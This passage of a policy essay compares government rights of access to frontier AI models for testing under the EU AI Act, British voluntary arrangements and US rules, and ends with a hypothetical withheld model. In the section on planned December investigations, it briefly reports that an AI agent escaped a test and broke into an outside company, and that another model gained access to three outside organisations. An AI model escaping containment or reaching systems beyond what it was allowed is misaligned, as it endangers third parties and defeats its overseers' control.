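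The systemic risk category covers the largest models, usually those trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetical operations. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* explains that a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching that level, or of expecting it to. The Commission should therefore learn about a large model while it is still in training, whereas the UK institute learns about one when the developer chooses to mention it.

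The Commission published detailed rules in July 2026, and they took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission request a remote connection, the source code, the model weights, the servers that run the model, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also set a minimum connection speed, so that a company can't comply by offering a connection too slow to use. It must request only what suits the purpose of the evaluation. The British government requested the weights in 2023 and gave up when the companies refused, whereas the Commission can now threaten a fine.

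Under *Article 101*, the European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3 percent limit applies once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can fine a developer for refusing access without having to show that the model is dangerous.

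Before fining a company, the Commission must send it the preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Challenging a decision in the EU courts does not normally suspend it, so a developer that contested a demand for access would have to comply in the meantime unless a judge ordered otherwise.

The rules also address the personal ties of outside experts, but not those of anyone else. When the Commission appoints an expert, it must consider whether the expert shares staff, managers or owners with a developer, and whether the two have had a contract in at least the previous 12 months. The expert must also declare any interests. A past job at a developer is therefore a factor for the Commission to weigh, but it need not look back further than a year.

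Officials would rather not use most of these powers. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, from the European Commission, describes technical talks with developers as the "first tool of choice" and reserves compulsion for cases where talks are not enough. The EU has in effect kept a cooperative arrangement and added a penalty to it.

### Whether the power reaches unreleased models

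Article 92 does not mention release dates, so whether it applies to a model before launch depends on what the Act counts as a general-purpose model and on the exemptions for research.

The Act's definition and its exemptions both favour the developer. The definition leaves out models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before it places them on the market. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal memorandum from the private evaluator Apollo Research, also cites a recital, one of the explanatory notes in the Act's preamble, under which developers' obligations begin once a model is on the market. Article 2 adds a broader exemption for "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market or into service (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 2*). A further exemption, for models that exist solely for scientific research, does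 not cover a company preparing a commercial product. Such a company can rely on the broader exemption, since a recital on the Future of Life Institute's website confirms that it includes product-oriented testing.

On the plainest reading, a developer that has finished training a model and is only testing it can refuse the Commission access. The UK institute does its pre-release work during this same period.

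Other parts of the European rules, however, suggest that the Act covers at least some of what happens before a model's launch. The Commission's guidelines, as PPC Land quotes them, treat a model's life as beginning at the start of its main training run. The European Commission's *General FAQ* tells developers to notify the Commission while they are still developing a model with systemic risk. The law firm Freshfields reads the Act as requiring developers to assess risks and protect such a model from theft throughout its life.

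But a duty to assess risks before release does not give the Commission a right to examine the model at that point. The Commission could enforce the duty afterwards, by looking at a model already on sale and asking what the company had done to test it. Expecting such questions gives a developer a useful reason to test carefully, but no official gets to try the model before release.

Pistillo offers a possible way around the exemption, since developers often use a model internally before they sell it. In the memorandum, Pistillo argues that this use brings a model within the Act unless its sole purpose is scientific research, while testing before any internal use stays outside. The Commission's guidelines support this argument because they list use for internal processes as an example of placing a model on the market. However, a recital counts against it by excluding purely internal uses that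 aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. Pistillo accepts that the question is open. A company whose engineers in Dublin already write commercial software with an unreleased model would presumably find the exemption harder to claim than one whose staff in California were only testing it.

Updates may give the Commission another way to get access before release. The guidelines treat a company's later development of a model as part of that model's lifecycle. If a new version builds on one that Europeans can already buy, the Commission could argue that it is examining a model it already supervises. That would matter a great deal, since developers now release updates every few weeks, but it would not help with a model built from a new training run.

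The July rules also let the Commission issue emergency orders, including one that keeps a model off the market. To issue one, the Commission needs an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act. Such an order could stop a European launch, but it wouldn't by itself give testers access to the model.

### The investigations planned for December

The Commission's first enforcement cases may settle part of the argument about research. In summer 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as relayed in Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026), reports that the office found the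 documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that requests had gone to developers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

On 9 October the Commission also convened its independent experts for a special meeting on models escaping control (European Commission, *AI Scientific Panel*). On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open before the end of the month. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, adds that the decision could slip to January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

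Lawyers doubt that the Act covers the incidents, because both happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission might also be helped by Article 2, which excludes testing in real-world conditions from the research exemption, according to the copy published by the German data protection firm DATUREX. A regulator could argue that a test that broke into real companies took place in real-world conditions, although the exclusion seems to be meant for planned trials, not accidents.

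These cases concern escapes, and neither company is accused of refusing to hand over a model. The reported requests are for information, which developers must also supply or risk a fine. A demand for the models themselves could follow if the information is inadequate. But if the EU courts accept that the exemption covers an escape during testing, developers will find it easier to argue that the exemption also covers a model nobody outside the company has used.

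### Britain's delayed promise

In May 2024, Britain's Commons science committee expressed "major concern" that the institute could not get access to developers' future models, Research Professional News reported. Labour's manifesto that summer promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. Labour won the election in July, and the new government said it would seek to legislate, but it did not introduce a bill.

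A year later, ministers were avoiding the subject. In July 2025 a member of Parliament asked whether the government planned to give the institute statutory powers. The government replied that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use, and did not mention the institute (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). In October a member of the House of Lords asked whether the institute would get binding regulatory functions. In her answer, also on Parallel Parliament, Baroness Lloyd praised the institute's research and repeated the policy on existing regulators.

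Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, gave a fuller defence in February 2026, when Baroness Chakrabarti asked him which regulators could block a dangerous system before its release (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026). Narayan named a data law that restricts automated decisions, and said that in most other areas regulators checked compliance after release. Chakrabarti objected that medicines need approval in advance. Narayan thought AI was more like the internet, and called the combination of early testing by the institute and later enforcement by regulators "an appropriate starting position".

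This is a reasonable defence as long as developers cooperate. But the institute's access before release was voluntary, with no law behind it, and seven months later the institute missed Mythos 5.1. In the meantime, ministers held the same position. When a member of Parliament asked in April about requiring independent safety assessments, Narayan again pointed to regulation at the point of use. In May a minister told the Commons that developers faced existing regulations and "some voluntary requirements on top of that", according to Westminster Brief's transcript.

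Support for legislation grew during 2026, mostly outside the government. In a Lords debate in June, one member backed an AI bill covering all sectors and proposed that a committee of both Houses examine it first (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In July the government was instead promoting a "regulation for growth Bill" (Westminster Brief). *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say* (Figueiredo, 2026) describes an event in Parliament on 7 September at which speakers asked for licences for advanced AI and a statutory footing for the institute. The same month, a parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill.

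Business Quarter reported in December that Andy Burnham, by then prime minister, had indicated that international principles should come first. On 30 November he had proposed a "Manchester Compact", which would include human oversight and independent checks. An international agreement could bind the American government as well as American companies, which no British statute can do. But an agreement could take years, and in the meantime the institute would have no more power than it had in 2023.

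### The American duty that lasted 15 months

The United States came closest to a legal right of access in October 2023, when President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial supplies, to make developers of the largest models report to the government. The threshold was 10²⁶ training operations, ten times the European one. Companies had to describe their training plans, how they protected the model weights, and the results of their own red-teaming, but they did not have to let officials test the models.

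Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. The US center's voluntary memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic, then five months old, stayed in effect.

Congress has not replaced the duty. In September 2025 senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would set up a testing programme in the Energy Department, require developers to supply code, training data and model weights on request, and ban the release of models from companies that did not take part. The penalty would be at least $1 million a day. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027. The House bill to increase the US center's budget would not give the center the power to demand a model.

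The federal executive branch has kept to voluntary arrangements, but California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from models they use internally, as Pistillo notes. It therefore covers unreleased models more clearly than the EU's AI Act does, though the companies carry out the assessments themselves.

### The case for a legal right

A statutory right of access would provide continuity because it passes from one minister or director to the next without being renegotiated. Concern about continuity was partly behind the Commons committee's worry in 2024 about future models and the call in 2026 for a statutory footing. In the United States, Biden's legal duty was revoked with one signature while the voluntary agreements continued, but that duty rested on an executive order. Repealing a statute takes a vote of the legislature, which is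 slower and happens in public. A government that disliked the law could still cut the testers' funding, so continuity would also depend on the budget.

Equal treatment is probably the better argument. Under a voluntary system, a company that refuses saves its engineers' time and keeps its flaws private, while more cooperative rivals take on the burden of testing. Meta declined to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice in 2025, but Article 92 still applies to it. The 28 organisations that asked Trump to publish his framework had a related complaint, that only the largest companies knew the terms. The Commission chooses which models to evaluate, and might choose the company it likes least. But unlike a tester who calls a friend, it has to state its reasons, and a developer can challenge those reasons in court.

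A legal right of access would also make testers more independent by easing the pressure to stay on good terms with developers. Geoffrey Irving acknowledged this, though he did not campaign for a statute. The right would not remove the pressures that come from ministers hoping for investment or testers hoping for jobs. The Commission has conflicting interests too, since it has to promote European technology as well as regulate it.

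### The case against, and the replies

British ministers prefer the voluntary route partly for its speed. Michelle Donelan argued that legislation would take too long, but that argument is much weaker now that three years have passed, which is enough time to have written a law.

A more serious worry is that involving lawyers would make cooperation slower and narrower. In summer 2025, OpenAI kept adapting its safeguards and the access it gave the British testers as they found flaws. No official could have specified those changes in advance in a formal request. A company compelled to give access may supply only what the request lists and wait until the deadline to answer each further question.

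The Commission prefers to talk to companies first and keep its legal power in reserve. Article 92 provides for a "structured dialogue" before any demand for access. Voluntary access also continues in Europe. Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to Mythos before the powers took effect, according to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. It is too early to know whether companies will volunteer as much now that officials can fine them. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered after the summer's escapes were apparently insufficient, but the formal requests did get replies.

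The technology industry worries most about leaks. In its April response to the Commission's draft rules, CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association for computer and internet companies, called the proposed access to models "clearly disproportionate" because officials could demand source code, model weights and the same access as employees. It also feared that an expert who tested several rivals' models could carry secrets from one company to another, or give them all the same advice and so the same weaknesses. The Commission conceded some points, but not the most important ones.

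| Subject | What CCIA Europe wanted | Rule adopted in July |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of access | A remote connection where possible, and deeper access only as a last resort | Weights, source code and employee-level access, where appropriate to the evaluation |
| Records of the Commission's tests | Developers always keep them | The Commission can have logging switched off to protect the evaluation |
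| Outside experts | A formal right to object | Developers can submit reasons, but have no veto |
| Time to answer preliminary findings | At least four weeks, instead of the draft's 14 days | At least 21 days |
| Emergency orders before formal proceedings | None | Kept |

The fear of leaks is reasonable, and a law would not make a government's copy of the weights harder to steal. Still, some of the objections are to practices that developers have accepted voluntarily. CCIA Europe argued that switching off logs would conflict with security rules, but in 2023 three leading developers agreed to keep no logs of the British government's tests. The UK institute's staff also work with several rivals at once. The companies evidently find these risks tolerable when they have some choice about whom to trust, which is the strongest point in favour of goodwill. The Commission tries to substitute for that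 choice by making experts agree to confidentiality and checking their security arrangements before it appoints them.

A related complaint is that a legal right makes access legalistic. A developer can contest whether its model falls under the Act, whether a request is proportionate and whether an expert is independent. CCIA Europe also argued that the underlying laws allow emergency orders only against finished systems, and that the Commission had therefore exceeded its powers by giving itself the right to issue them against models. The procedural rules can be very fussy, such as the one limiting a company's reply to preliminary findings to 50 pages in type of at least 12 points. Because a model may be obsolete in three months, a year of litigation could make the eventual test worthless.

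But those procedures also protect developers from arbitrary officials, and the voluntary system has nothing comparable. When the White House put export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026, the controls took effect at once. A company worried about political pressure might prefer a regulator who has to give written reasons.

The most important objection for Britain is that a national law gives it little power over a foreign company, especially one whose own government wants something else. Narayan made a similar point in October, when he warned that a country relying on someone else's technology could not count on any outcome being permanent. The reply is that American developers want British and European customers and will accept some conditions to keep them, though how much they will accept depends on what the US government threatens to do.

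### One withheld model under three sets of rules

Suppose a Californian developer finishes training a model on 1 March and plans to supply it on 1 April to a group of American companies. A White House office asks it not to show the model to any foreign government until American testers have finished. The developer has a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, of which €5 billion comes from the EU and €1 billion from Britain. (The figures are invented, but the request resembles the one behind the Mythos 5.1 affair.)

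With only a voluntary agreement, the British institute gets no access. The developer tells its contacts there that it is sorry and cannot share the model for now. It has probably broken no law, and if the agreement is secret, outsiders can't tell whether it has broken its word. An old friend at the company might usefully explain what is happening, but couldn't overrule the White House. But if Washington changes its mind on 20 March, the developer can provide access the next day.

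The EU starts in a better position, because the developer had to notify the Commission when the model passed the training threshold. The Commission consults the board and demands access. The developer replies that the model is still in testing and that the research exemption applies. The Commission could try to show that staff in a European office already use the model, or that it is an update of one on sale in Europe, but either argument might take months to resolve. If the developer then releases the model only to American companies, it may never reach the European market, and an order keeping it off that market would cost the developer nothing. The Commission has strong leverage only when the developer wants to sell to Europeans. Refusing access could then cost the developer up to €600 million, and a European ban would put €5 billion a year at risk. The Commission would probably get the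 model, but too late for a pre-release test.

A British statute could avoid that delay by requiring any developer that sells AI services in Britain to give the institute access 20 business days before releasing a model anywhere in the world, with the same 3 percent penalty. The institute could then demand the model by 4 March, and the developer could not claim a research exemption because the statute would not include one.

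A legal right of access would help if the White House had only made a request. The developer could tell American officials that British law left it no choice, and its lawyers would find a legal duty more persuasive than a promise, so the request might fail. But Washington could issue an order, like the export controls of June 2026, and the developer would then break American law by obeying British law. It could pay the British fine, stop selling in Britain and lose €1 billion a year, or rely on whatever excuse the British statute allowed. Any of these would probably look better to the developer than defying the government that controls its exports. Britain might also struggle to collect the fine, since American courts do not generally enforce other countries' penalties and much of the company's money would be in America.

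British ministers might hesitate before it came to that. At the February hearing, Lord Rook told Narayan of rumours that Britain's eagerness for a technology deal with the United States was weakening its ties with other countries. Narayan denied this. Even so, a minister negotiating with Washington would have an obvious reason not to fine an American company for doing what Washington wanted. Only an agreement between the two governments, in which Washington promised not to block British tests, could remove this conflict. Washington could break that promise too, but it would then have to answer to an ally and not just to a testing institute.

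Now suppose the order never comes and the developer complies on 4 March. The law has given the institute access to a model, but the staff still have to know what to do with it. If their request omitted the version without safeguards, they may spend a week testing a public version that refuses to answer. If they asked for the weights, they need secure computers and people who can trace what happens inside the model. An inexperienced team could waste most of its four weeks building tests.

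The Commission faces the same difficulty, because its decision must specify the components and technical means it wants. According to Pisonero Hernández, only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The UK institute has more than 100 technical staff but no legal power. The office can appoint outside experts, but many of the best candidates will have worked for a developer. Someone who has built safeguards, or spent years breaking them, can draft a request that makes it hard for a company's lawyers to supply the wrong version of the model and claim to have complied.
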